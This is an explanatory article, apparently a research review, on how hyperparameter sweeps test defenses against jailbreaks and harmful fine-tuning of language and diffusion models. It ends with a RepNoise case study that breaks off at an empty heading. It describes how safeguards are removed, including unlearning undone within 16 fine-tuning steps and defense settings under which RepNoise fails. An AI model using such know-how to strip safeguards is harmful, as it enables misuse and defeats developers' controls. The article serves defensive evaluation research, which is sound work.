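# Hyperparameter Search as a Test of Adversarial Defenses for Generative Models

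## What is being tested: defenses, attacks and their settings

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new content, such as text or images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish these systems from predictive AI, which assigns labels or scores to existing data. The two kinds relevant here are large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image over many small steps. Developers train both to withhold certain outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon. An adversarial defense is a change to the model, or to the software around it, meant to prevent those outputs even when someone is deliberately trying to get them. Vassilev and colleagues call the attacker's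 goal "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

Every defense has settings, such as how much noise it adds or how long it trains, and so does every attack. A defense may work against one combination of attack settings and fail against another. Hyperparameter search, which systematically tries many combinations, was first used to build better models. Researchers who test defenses use it to look for a combination that breaks the defense.

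### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can target a model's input, its internal activations or its weights. Attacks on the input need only the ability to send requests and read the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. These attacks include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past the model's restrictions. An image generator's input has two parts, the text prompt and the random noise from which the picture starts. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, covers attacks on both.

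Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes an input. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can alter them during the computation without changing anything else. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and changes to them last. Attackers usually change them through harmful fine-tuning, which is further training on harmful examples to remove the safeguards. This requires control over the weights. Anyone has that control once a developer publishes them, and companies grant part of it when they sell fine-tuning as a service.

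Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared all three routes in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They ran five input attacks and six attacks on activations or weights against language models that had gone through refusal training or "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Che and colleagues also point out that input tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, because there are more 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Evaluators can't try every change to the weights either, so the harm they find there is also a lower bound.

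### Hyperparameters and how to search them

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training or attacking, rather than a value the model learns. A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter of a defense or an attack. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write a learning algorithm as a function A that takes data D and a configuration λ and returns a model, h = A(D, λ). A performance measure then gives the model a score, f(λ). There is usually no usable formula for f, so finding its value at a single λ requires a full training run, which can take hours or days.

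A few hyperparameters recur in work on defenses. The noise scale is the size of the random or adversarial disturbance that a defense applies to inputs, activations or weights. A loss weight sets how much one training goal counts relative to another. If a defense minimizes L_useful + β · L_safe, then β is a loss weight, and raising it gives safety more influence on training but may make the model less useful. Training length is the number of steps or passes over the data. It matters to both the defender, who trains the safeguard into the model, and the attacker, who tries to train it out. Attackers who fine-tune also choose a learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

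Chance also affects the score. Training often starts from random values and goes through its data in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so changing only the seed shows how much results vary by chance. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that new seeds could be enough to make two published defenses fail.

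A sweep runs many configurations and records the result of each. Its search budget is the number of configurations, or the compute they use. In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. This is simple and easy to repeat, but the number of runs multiplies with every added hyperparameter (five values for each of four hyperparameters make 625 runs), and the search never tests values between the grid points.

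In random search, the researcher sets a range for each hyperparameter and draws configurations from it at random. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows that, with 60 trials over six hyperparameters, a grid covers only about two values of each, while random draws cover 60. Bergstra and Bengio showed in 2012 that random search often beats a grid, particularly when only a few hyperparameters make much difference. However, random draws can miss a whole region by chance.

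Bayesian search uses past trials to choose the next one. It fits a fast statistical model to the results so far, which gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for any untried configuration. It then picks the configuration with the best combination of the two, for instance the highest μ + ησ when the aim is a high score. The larger η is, the more the search explores untested regions instead of staying near the best result so far. The developers of the Go program AlphaGo used Bayesian search to raise its win rate in self-play from 50% to 66.5%, according to Franceschi and colleagues. The method typically needs far fewer trials than a grid or random draws, but running many trials at once is harder because each choice depends on earlier results.

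### The robustness claim

Let d stand for a defense with its configuration settled, a for an attack configuration and s for a seed. Write H(d, a, s) for the harm the model does after the attack and U(d, a, s) for the general ability it has left. To call d robust is to claim that

H(d, a, s) < φ for every a in A and every s in S with U(d, a, s) ≥ u.

Here φ is the level of harm at which the defender concedes failure. A is the set of attack configurations the threat model allows, S is the set of seeds, and u is the utility constraint, the minimum ability a model must keep for the attack to count. The threshold follows *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defense against harmful fine-tuning and counts such an attack as successful once it pushes a chosen safety metric above φ.

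The claim has no definite content unless A is stated. Qi and colleagues draw a comparison with ratings for household safes. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover explosives or longer attacks. A developer who calls a safeguard durable without qualification in effect includes every possible change to the weights in A. The threat model should also specify what the attacker knows. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which sets out rules for classifying such studies, treats a test of one fixed attack against one fixed defense as non-adaptive. Such a test cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defense and adjust to it.

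A defense that ruins the model may satisfy the inequality only because no attacked version of the model is capable enough to reach the floor u. If u is instead a fraction of the defended model's own score, ruining the model lowers the floor. In both cases, the claim also requires the defended model to be about as capable as the undefended one before any attack. Rosati and colleagues call this condition stability.

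Three searches follow from the formula. An attack sweep holds d fixed and looks for the a and s that do the most harm while meeting the floor. That maximum harm is H\*(d). The robustness claim is that H\*(d) < φ, and the attack sweep tests this directly. Since a sweep tries only part of A, the maximum it finds can be lower than H\*(d) but, scoring errors aside, not higher. Cutting the sweep short can therefore make the defense look more robust than it is.

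A defense sweep varies d to find the version with the lowest H\*(d) that still leaves the model useful, which shows what a method can do at its best. A full version would run an attack sweep for every defense configuration, so 40 configurations on each side would mean 1,600 attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on activations and weights, used fewer runs by tuning defenses against one fixed attack and then running fresh attack sweeps against the winners. Without the fresh sweeps, each defense would be scored only against the attack used to tune it, which could make it look stronger than it is. A defense sweep that tries too few settings can make a sound method look weak, because it may miss the settings that work well.

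The baseline, meaning the undefended model or rival defense used for comparison, also needs a search. Otherwise we can't tell how much of a new defense's lead comes from the method and how much from the effort spent tuning it. If b is a rival defense, the gap H\*(b) − H\*(d) means little unless b got defense and attack sweeps as thorough as those for d. Franceschi and colleagues describe an example from ordinary machine learning, a sentiment analysis study in which carefully tuned logistic regression reached 91.56% accuracy and two far more elaborate convolutional neural networks scored 91.58% and 92.22%. If the logistic regression had been badly tuned, the networks' advantage would have looked much bigger than it was.

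### Scoring harm

A test can produce thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so H usually comes from another model. It can be based on a harmfulness classifier, a model trained to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. Rosati and colleagues averaged the scores that such a classifier gave to the "harmful" label for each question and answer in the test set. H can also be the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a classifier, a chat model with grading instructions, or a search for refusal phrases.

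A success rate can hide large differences between models, even when it is zero. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), four models all scored 0% when they always produced the most likely next token, but they differed by two orders of magnitude on a measure based on the probability of harmful continuations.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a finer score that gives credit only for answers an attacker could use. A language model reads the request and the response, decides whether the response is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rates how specific and how convincing it is. Both ratings run from 1 to 5 and are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

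score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to a refusal and to a willing reply with no useful content. A reply rated 4 for specific and 3 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human grades on 1,361 responses. On average, StrongREJECT's scores were too high by 0.012, while those from searching for refusal phrases were too high by 0.484. Much of that gap comes from "empty" jailbreaks, where the model agrees to help and then says nothing useful. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the outputs were generally vacuous or incoherent.

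Other judges disagree widely. On 596 responses with human labels, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that a dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three chat-model judges caught between 6% and 65%. The same model under the same attack can thus look safe or unsafe depending on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Its sample was hard, containing only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result does not carry over to plain refusals.

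An attack sweep that tries thousands of variants and keeps the highest score selects for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's real failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds this effect in an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. One correction it proposes is to multiply the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. At a precision of 0.5, a reported success rate of 60% becomes 30%.

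### Why ability needs its own score

A low harm score proves little by itself. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks and defenses for language models, notes that a defense can make a model safe but useless by having it refuse everything. A broken model also scores low, because it cannot explain anything, harmful or not. Che and colleagues' results on unlearning show how misleading a low score can be. They measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice biology questions, on which guessing scores about 0.25, and conversational ability with the MT-Bench benchmark.

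| Model | Hazardous knowledge before attack | After the strongest attack on activations or weights | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

After the strongest attack, the TAR model showed the least hazardous knowledge, scoring 0.36, while the other seven methods in the comparison scored 0.57 or higher. But the TAR model often struggled to produce fluent text even before it was attacked. Che and colleagues therefore subtract the loss in general ability from the loss in hazardous knowledge and scale the result so that 1 is ideal. Before attack, representation rerouting scores 0.96 and TAR scores 0.09.

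Attacks need the same check, because a judge can also give a high harm score to a model whose general abilities the attack has badly damaged. When Hossain and colleagues ran a hyperparameter sweep to maximize the StrongREJECT score without requiring the model to keep its abilities, the language model Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their main results include only attacks that reduce the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

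## What a search can and cannot prove

An attack sweep finds only a lower bound on H\*(d). A single configuration that raises harm to φ while the model keeps its abilities refutes the robustness claim. Even a thousand failed configurations do not establish an upper bound, because each shows only that one attack did not work with one seed.

### One success against many failures

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works. The paper is mainly about image classifiers, which an attacker fools by changing a picture slightly, but generative models raise the same problem. It advises anyone who has built a defense to try as hard as possible to break it. Running well-known attacks with their default hyperparameters is not enough, because researchers chose those defaults while attacking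 older defenses, and these settings may work badly on a new one.

A successful attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the threat model. Suppose a developer says that a safeguard withstands 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. An attack that needs 5,000 steps is useful to know about but does not refute this claim. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which builds safeguards by filtering training data, makes a similarly limited claim that its models appear to resist more fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried. Even that comparison is rough, since models, data, batch sizes and other hyperparameters differ between studies.

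Carlini and colleagues also recommend picking the strongest attack separately for each test example. Suppose one attack configuration works on half of the harmful prompts and another works on the other half. Reporting only the best configuration gives a success rate of 50%, although an attacker who runs both gets an answer to every prompt. Counting a prompt as broken if any configuration succeeds on it requires no new attacks after the sweep and gives a tighter lower bound on the success rate an attacker can reach. But this count also includes every response the judge wrongly marked as a success, so someone has to check the responses behind it.

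When every attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attacks were weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a test for weak attacks on image classifiers. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer. For each test image, they make some slightly altered copies and others altered by the maximum the threat model allows, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The new classifier has a known weakness, because it gives the most heavily altered copies a different label from the original image. They then rerun the attack from the defense's original evaluation on this classifier. If the attack misses the known weakness, its failure against the real defense is little evidence that the defense is strong.

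The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. Passing the test proves less than failing it, since an attack may find the planted weakness and still miss a real one. A version for harmful fine-tuning would also need a different way of planting the weakness, because the attacker changes the weights, not the input. A simpler check is to confirm that the same sweep succeeds on the undefended model. This catches broken attack code, but not a defense that disrupts one kind of attack while remaining open to others.

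The 2019 guidelines have not prevented these mistakes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that 13 defenses published later were less robust than their developers had estimated.

Only a proof can put an upper bound on harm. For image classifiers, some methods prove that no change smaller than a given size will alter the label. Carlini and colleagues point out that these proofs usually cover only the specific images tested. In 2019, the best defenses without proofs also appeared to withstand changes orders of magnitude larger than defenses with proofs did.

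### The chance of a miss

Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault. The same arithmetic applies to an attack sweep. Suppose a share p of the configurations in the search range breaks a defense. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss them with probability

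(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5% and n is 40, a defense with this weakness would survive such a sweep with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Share of configurations that break the defense | Chance that 40 random trials all miss | Trials needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 67% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |

The formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters. *Random Search for Hyperparameters*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that 59 draws have a 95% chance of reaching the best 5% of configurations whether there are three hyperparameters or thirty. But reaching the best 5% does not guarantee finding a successful attack, because most of the configurations in it may fail. The region that succeeds may be much smaller, and it tends to shrink as an attack gains hyperparameters. If an attack works only when each of two hyperparameters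 lies in the right fifth of its range, p is 4%, and 40 trials miss that region 20% of the time. With four such hyperparameters, p is 0.16%, and 40 trials miss it 94% of the time.

In practice nobody knows p, so the formula is more useful for working out which values of p a failed search makes unlikely. If p were 7.2% or more, 40 random trials would all fail no more than 5% of the time. Forty failures are therefore fair evidence against a weak region that fills more than about 7% of the range, but little evidence against smaller ones. The evidence is weaker still if success depends on the seed. If the configurations in the weak region work with only half of all seeds, each trial is half as likely to succeed, and for a p of 5% the chance that all 40 trials fail rises from 13% to 36%.

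The share p also depends on the range the researcher chose. If the range excludes the weak region, p is zero and no number of trials will find it. A wider range may include the weak region, but it spreads the trials more thinly. Doubling the ranges of four hyperparameters makes the search space 16 times as large. If the added space holds no further weaknesses, p falls from 5% to 0.3%, and the chance that all 40 trials miss is 88%.

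The sampling scale also matters. If the highest learning rate in a range is 1,000 times the lowest, sampling uniformly on a linear scale puts 90% of the trials within a factor of ten of the highest rate, while sampling uniformly on a logarithmic scale puts a third of them there.

The formula does not apply to Bayesian search, because its trials are not independent. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* describes two Bayesian methods, which choose trials by their expected improvement on the results so far. If harm rises gradually toward the weak region, such a search can follow that rise and reach the region in far fewer trials than random search. But if the weak region is small and surrounded by failures, those failures lower the predicted score for the whole neighborhood, and the search may not sample there. The chance of missing the region can then be higher than (1 − p)ⁿ.

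Hossain and colleagues used Optuna to run 40 trials for each pair of model and attack. By default, Optuna uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones, so the 13% figure does not apply to their sweeps. Researchers who want to calculate a miss probability could reserve part of the search budget for random draws and apply the formula only to those.

### The best of many noisy results

A sweep can also make a lucky configuration look like a better one. Suppose a researcher tries 30 defense configurations that are equally good, and the seed shifts each harm score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 30 results lies on average 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, so the researcher sees an apparent improvement of about 6 points that is due only to chance. This selection effect grows slowly with the search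 budget, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 configurations to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

Real configurations do differ in quality, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The winner then scores 8.7 points above average, and half of that lead is due to luck.

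The remedy is to choose the winner with one set of runs and measure it with another. A configuration that was lucky with the first seeds has no advantage with new ones, so in the first example the expected gain falls from 6 points to zero. The average of five new runs has a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points, which is small enough to expose a false gain of 6 points.

New seeds do not correct for luck in the choice of prompts. With 100 prompts and a true attack success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5 points. A configuration may score highest because it suits those 100 prompts, and it will still suit them with a new seed. Testing it on prompts held out of the sweep removes this part of the error.

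The selection effect exaggerates harm in an attack sweep, such as when an attacker fine-tunes a model with 30 seeds and keeps the most harmful result. That model may really be more harmful than the others, and the robustness claim covers every seed, so averaging over new seeds could hide a real failure. The tester should instead score the same model again on held-out prompts.

A developer who trains a defense with many seeds may get one set of weights that really is stronger. Testing those weights against new attack seeds and prompts can confirm this. A claim about the method in general also requires training the defense again with new seeds.

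Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often selection goes wrong in ordinary machine learning. They reanalyzed records from several large tuning studies, where each configuration had one score on the validation data used to choose a winner and another on separate test data. "Overtuning" means that the final choice did worse on the test data than a configuration that had led earlier in the search. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the search ended with a configuration worse than the first or default one.

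Longer searches overtuned more often, though the increase leveled off. Larger datasets and repeated validation on different splits of the data reduced overtuning. Two Bayesian methods overtuned slightly more often than random search but by smaller amounts, and one of them found configurations that did better on the test data.

The remedies have drawbacks. Repeated validation takes more compute. Reserving separate data to choose the winner leaves less for the search, and Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made the results worse. Testers who divide a few hundred harmful prompts between searching and final scoring face a similar tradeoff. The 10% figure may not hold for defenses, since most of the studies involved predictions from tables of data.

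### Hyperparameter deception

The choice of search range can mislead even when noise is not the problem. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, use the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where method J beats method K in one search and loses to it in another.

Their main example compares optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on a small batch of data. Heavy Ball adds momentum, so each step partly continues the previous one. Adam also adapts the step size for each weight separately. An influential 2017 paper by Wilson and colleagues had concluded that non-adaptive optimizers such as SGD and Heavy Ball do better than adaptive ones such as Adam.

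Cooper and colleagues repeated one of its experiments, which trains the image classifier VGG16 on a standard set of small pictures called CIFAR-10. They searched over the learning rate and left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. Adam came out behind, as it had in the original. They then searched over one more of Adam's hyperparameters. In simplified form, Adam changes each weight by

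α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. The usual value of ε is 10⁻⁸. If ε is instead much larger than √v, the denominator is almost the same for every weight, and Adam behaves like Heavy Ball with a learning rate proportional to α/ε. A search that includes large values of ε therefore lets Adam imitate its rival. With those values included, all three optimizers reached essentially the same accuracy.

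Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem. Cooper and colleagues trained with five seeds per configuration, and Adam's deficit in the first search was statistically significant. The deficit was real, but it applied only to Adam with ε near its default.

In a second example, they trained a small language model with Heavy Ball and with Nesterov, another momentum method. Nesterov did better when they searched a grid of nine learning rates, but Heavy Ball did better when they kept only four of the nine.

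To analyze such cases, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead a reader. The demon can run any search, with any range and seed, then delete the records of inconvenient searches and show the reader the rest. Its compute budget is limited to an average of t, and it cannot control what the random number generator produces from a seed. The demon represents the worst that could result from honest researchers' arbitrary choices.

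Let C be a conclusion such as "SGD beats Adam". Write B(C) if the reader believes C after seeing the records, and ◇B(C) if the demon can reliably bring about that belief within its budget. The reader is safe from deception if the demon could not have produced either belief at will:

not (◇B(C) and ◇B(not C))

The two VGG16 searches violate this condition, because one supports C and the other supports its opposite. Cooper and colleagues then define a more skeptical reader, B\*, who accepts C only if the ordinary reader would accept it and the demon could not have led the ordinary reader to the opposite view:

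B\*(C) = B(C) and not ◇B(not C)

The skeptical reader is safe because the demon can make the reader believe at most one of C and "not C". If the demon can make the reader believe C, then ◇B(not C) must be false, and if it can make the reader believe "not C", then ◇B(not C) must be true. The reader may still be wrong about which optimizer is better, and will often reach no conclusion.

Nobody can check every search the demon might run, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical rule for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this prevents deception if

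R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

Here t is the number of trials the demon can run, and γ limits how much the allowed search distributions can differ, so that no set of configurations is more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. Because R grows only with the square root of t, an honest researcher can guard against a demon that can run many more trials.

The number of trials the researcher needs rises steeply, however, as the allowed distributions differ more. Suppose trials come in groups of 10 and the demon can run 1,000 trials. If γ is 0.1, so that probabilities differ by at most about 11%, the researcher needs 17 groups, or 170 trials. If γ is 1, so that they can differ by a factor of 2.7, the researcher needs 1,485 groups, or 14,850 trials, far more than the demon can run. If one distribution covers a region that another leaves out, no finite γ is large enough and the guarantee no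 longer holds. The two VGG16 searches differ in this way, since the first included no large values of ε.

Cooper and colleagues tested a looser rule on VGG16. They adjusted the range for ε until Adam's accuracy began to fall, then trained 200 models each with SGD, Heavy Ball and Adam. They drew 11 results at random, recorded the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. SGD failed to beat Adam in 79% of the rounds, and Heavy Ball failed to beat it in 83%. A reader who requires 75% agreement can accept both conclusions, one who requires 80% can accept only the second, and one who requires 90% can accept neither.

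### From optimizers to attackers

Cooper and colleagues stress that their demon is not a real adversary. Only part of their method applies when the adversary is real, as when someone tries to remove a model's safeguards.

The lesson from the optimizer searches applies best to comparisons, such as the claim that defense J leaves less harm than defense K. A conveniently chosen search range can make either defense look better, just as it can with optimizers. A developer who tunes a new defense carefully and leaves its rival at the default settings repeats the mistake of the first VGG16 search.

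If a tester runs ten groups of attack trials and one group breaks the defense, that break disproves the claim that the defense is robust, provided it falls within the threat model and holds up on held-out prompts. A reader who required all ten groups to agree would reach no conclusion. Requiring unanimity makes sense only for concluding that the defense survived, and then only for the ranges the tester searched.

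Hiding a successful attack is also more misleading than hiding failed ones. One reproducible success refutes the robustness claim even if the tester hides 999 failed attacks, so a developer who publishes the 999 failures but hides the success misleads everyone. A tester's hidden failures do matter if the tester also claims that the defense is easy to break, because the number of attempts is part of the effort an attack requires. Hossain and colleagues report the average harm across malicious attacks alongside the maximum, partly to show how much searching an attacker might have to do.

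The limit on γ is the hardest condition to apply to an attacker. It requires all the allowed searches to cover similar regions of hyperparameter space, but an attacker has good reason to look where the evaluators did not, or to invent a method with hyperparameters that no earlier sweep included. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as the best attack takes, and a guarantee that holds up to a budget of t does not cover that adversary.

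Cooper and colleagues' advice to widen a hyperparameter's range until performance starts to fall is still useful. In an attack sweep, this means extending each range until harm drops or the model loses too much general ability. To check that an attack is long enough, Carlini and colleagues similarly suggest doubling the number of steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise. Either check can miss a second region farther out where the defense is weak.

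### Which way each error points

Here, the benefit of a defense means H\*(b) − H\*(d), the worst-case harm for the baseline minus the worst-case harm for the defended model. Underestimating H\*(d) or overestimating H\*(b) overstates the benefit, and the opposite errors understate it. A search is too narrow if it misses configurations that matter, which can happen even over a wide range if there are too few trials to cover it. A search is too wide if it counts configurations that the threat model or utility constraint rules out, or if it picks the best of many noisy results without retesting it.

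A defense sweep can also try many settings but score them against an attack that is too weak. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses against a weakened fine-tuning attack, and in the best case the StrongREJECT score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

| What the search covers | If it is too narrow | If it is too wide |
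|---|---|---|
| Settings of the new defense | Understates the benefit, because the search misses the best version | Overstates the benefit, because the winner was partly lucky |
| Attacks on the new defense | Overstates the benefit, because the search misses attacks that work | Understates the benefit, because invalid attacks or judge errors count as harm |
| Settings of a rival defense used as the baseline | Overstates the benefit, because the rival is poorly tuned | Understates the benefit, because the rival's winner was partly lucky |
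| Attacks on the baseline | Understates the benefit, because the baseline looks safer than it is | Overstates the benefit, because invalid attacks or judge errors make the baseline look worse |

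## A full case: the sweeps behind representation noising

Representation noising (RepNoise) is a defense against harmful fine-tuning that Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024. A developer applies it to a language model before releasing the weights and cannot intervene afterward. Besides their main result, the researchers published small sweeps over the defense's own settings, which show what happens when a developer moves away from the recommended configuration. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023.

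### How the defense works

Safety training often leaves harmful abilities intact and only stops the model from showing them, so brief fine-tuning can bring the harmful behavior back. RepNoise is meant to remove the information those abilities depend on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating usable information in the model's activations.

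The training loss has three terms:

L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

L_stability is the ordinary language-modeling loss on safe answers and refusals. This loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and keeping it low on this text preserves the model's normal behavior. L_ascent is the same loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and makes the model worse at producing those answers. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, and training lowers it. L_ascent is weighted by α and L_noise by β.

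The noise term is there because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its earlier layers still hold everything needed to write them. Let X be the input text, Z the activations and Y the output. The model computes Y from Z, so Y cannot carry more information about X than Z does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If Z were noise unrelated to X, both sides would be zero, and no later layer could recover what the text was about.

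To push activations toward noise, Rosati and colleagues needed a distance between two distributions that they could estimate from samples and use in training. They chose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(u, v), a similarity score that is 1 when two points coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. If x and x′ are activations from harmful text, and y and y′ are draws from a standard Gaussian, then

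MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

The first two averages measure similarity within each group, and the third measures similarity between the groups. When the distributions match, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. For example, in one dimension with σ = 1, MMD² is 1.06 if every activation equals 2. Moving all the activations to 0, the mean of the noise, lowers it to 0.16. It reaches zero only when the activations also have the same spread as the noise. RepNoise combines several values of σ so that both small and large differences count.

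A low MMD does not guarantee that the information is gone. The activations could look like Gaussian noise as a group while each harmful text still produced its own fixed activations, which a later layer could use to identify the text. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether RepNoise removes information.

Three details of the training procedure matter for the sweeps. The noise and ascent terms apply at every layer. Each harmful question appears in the training data twice, once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, and a mask leaves out the question itself so that the model can still understand it and refuse. The procedure uses the logarithm of the ascent loss because the loss itself can grow large enough to outweigh the other terms. The gradient of log L is the gradient of L divided by L, so the push weakens as the loss grows.

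### The main result

The recommended configuration is one training pass over 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe answers, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, α = 1 and β = 0.001. Rosati and colleagues tested it with six fine-tuning attacks, which combined three learning rates with either 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a question-and-answer dataset. The harm score is the average output of their harmfulness classifier.

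Under the strongest of the six attacks, which used the highest learning rate and the most examples, the undefended model scored 0.73 and the RepNoise model 0.12. Across all six, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model never exceeded 0.13. A model trained with the stability and ascent terms but no noise reached 0.77 under the strongest attack.

The defense had little effect on the model's general ability. Scores on seven standard benchmarks fell by at most 0.02, and the model learned harmless tasks about as well as before. However, on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the share it answered in full fell from 88% to 71%.

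In the main test the developer had the same harmful examples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defense. When they withheld whole categories of harm from the defense and attacked with those, the score stayed at or below 0.14. But an attack with 100 questions from a different dataset raised it to 0.74. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports overlap between the questions used for defense, attack and evaluation in this line of work, so some test questions may not have been new to the model.

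Stronger attacks broke the defense even on its home dataset. One appendix covers eight attack learning rates, and no harm score there exceeds 0.16. At two of those rates, the RepNoise model stopped writing fluent text while the undefended model stayed fluent, and at the highest rate both models broke down. Another appendix describes an attack at a rate between the two highest in that sweep, which raised harm to 0.74. The score had been 0.08 at the rate just below and 0.00 at the highest rate, where the model had broken down. A reader who saw only the eight-rate sweep would conclude that RepNoise held until the model stopped working.

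### Changing one defense setting at a time

Each defense sweep starts from the recommended configuration and changes one setting. Every score below comes from the strongest attack in the main test, under which the undefended model scored 0.73.

| Defense configuration | Harm after attack |
|---|---|
| Recommended | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled to 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 |
| Two epochs instead of one | 0.78 |
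| β = 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.38 |
| β = 4 | 0.65 |

Three of the five changes removed the protection completely. Surprisingly, one of these was a second epoch of training, which might be expected to strengthen a defense. Rosati and colleagues suspect that the method is sensitive because it adds noise to so many activations at once. Llama-2-7B computes 4,096 activations per token in each of its 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total. Rosati and colleagues suggest compressing the activations to their most important directions and adding noise only to those.

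These six rows are a small part of the search the paper describes. Its grid had 630 combinations of five values of α, six of β, seven learning rates and three training lengths. The results leave out α, which apparently made little difference, and the number of combinations that worked. They also include a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a β of 4, neither of which is in the stated grid. Each row changes only one setting, so the table cannot show whether a doubled learning rate would have worked with a different β.

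The number of training pairs used for the defense mattered too. With 1,000 pairs, the defense failed against most of the six attacks, with scores from 0.28 to 0.73. With 2,500 pairs, it kept the score at 0.12 or below against five of them but failed against the strongest, which scored 0.68. With 5,000 pairs, the strongest attack scored 0.00, but an attack with the same learning rate and a tenth as many examples scored 0.4. That entry has one decimal place where nearly all the others have two, so it may be a misprint for 0.04. If it is correct, the attack with more examples did less harm, perhaps because it ran longer and broke the model.

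### What β controls

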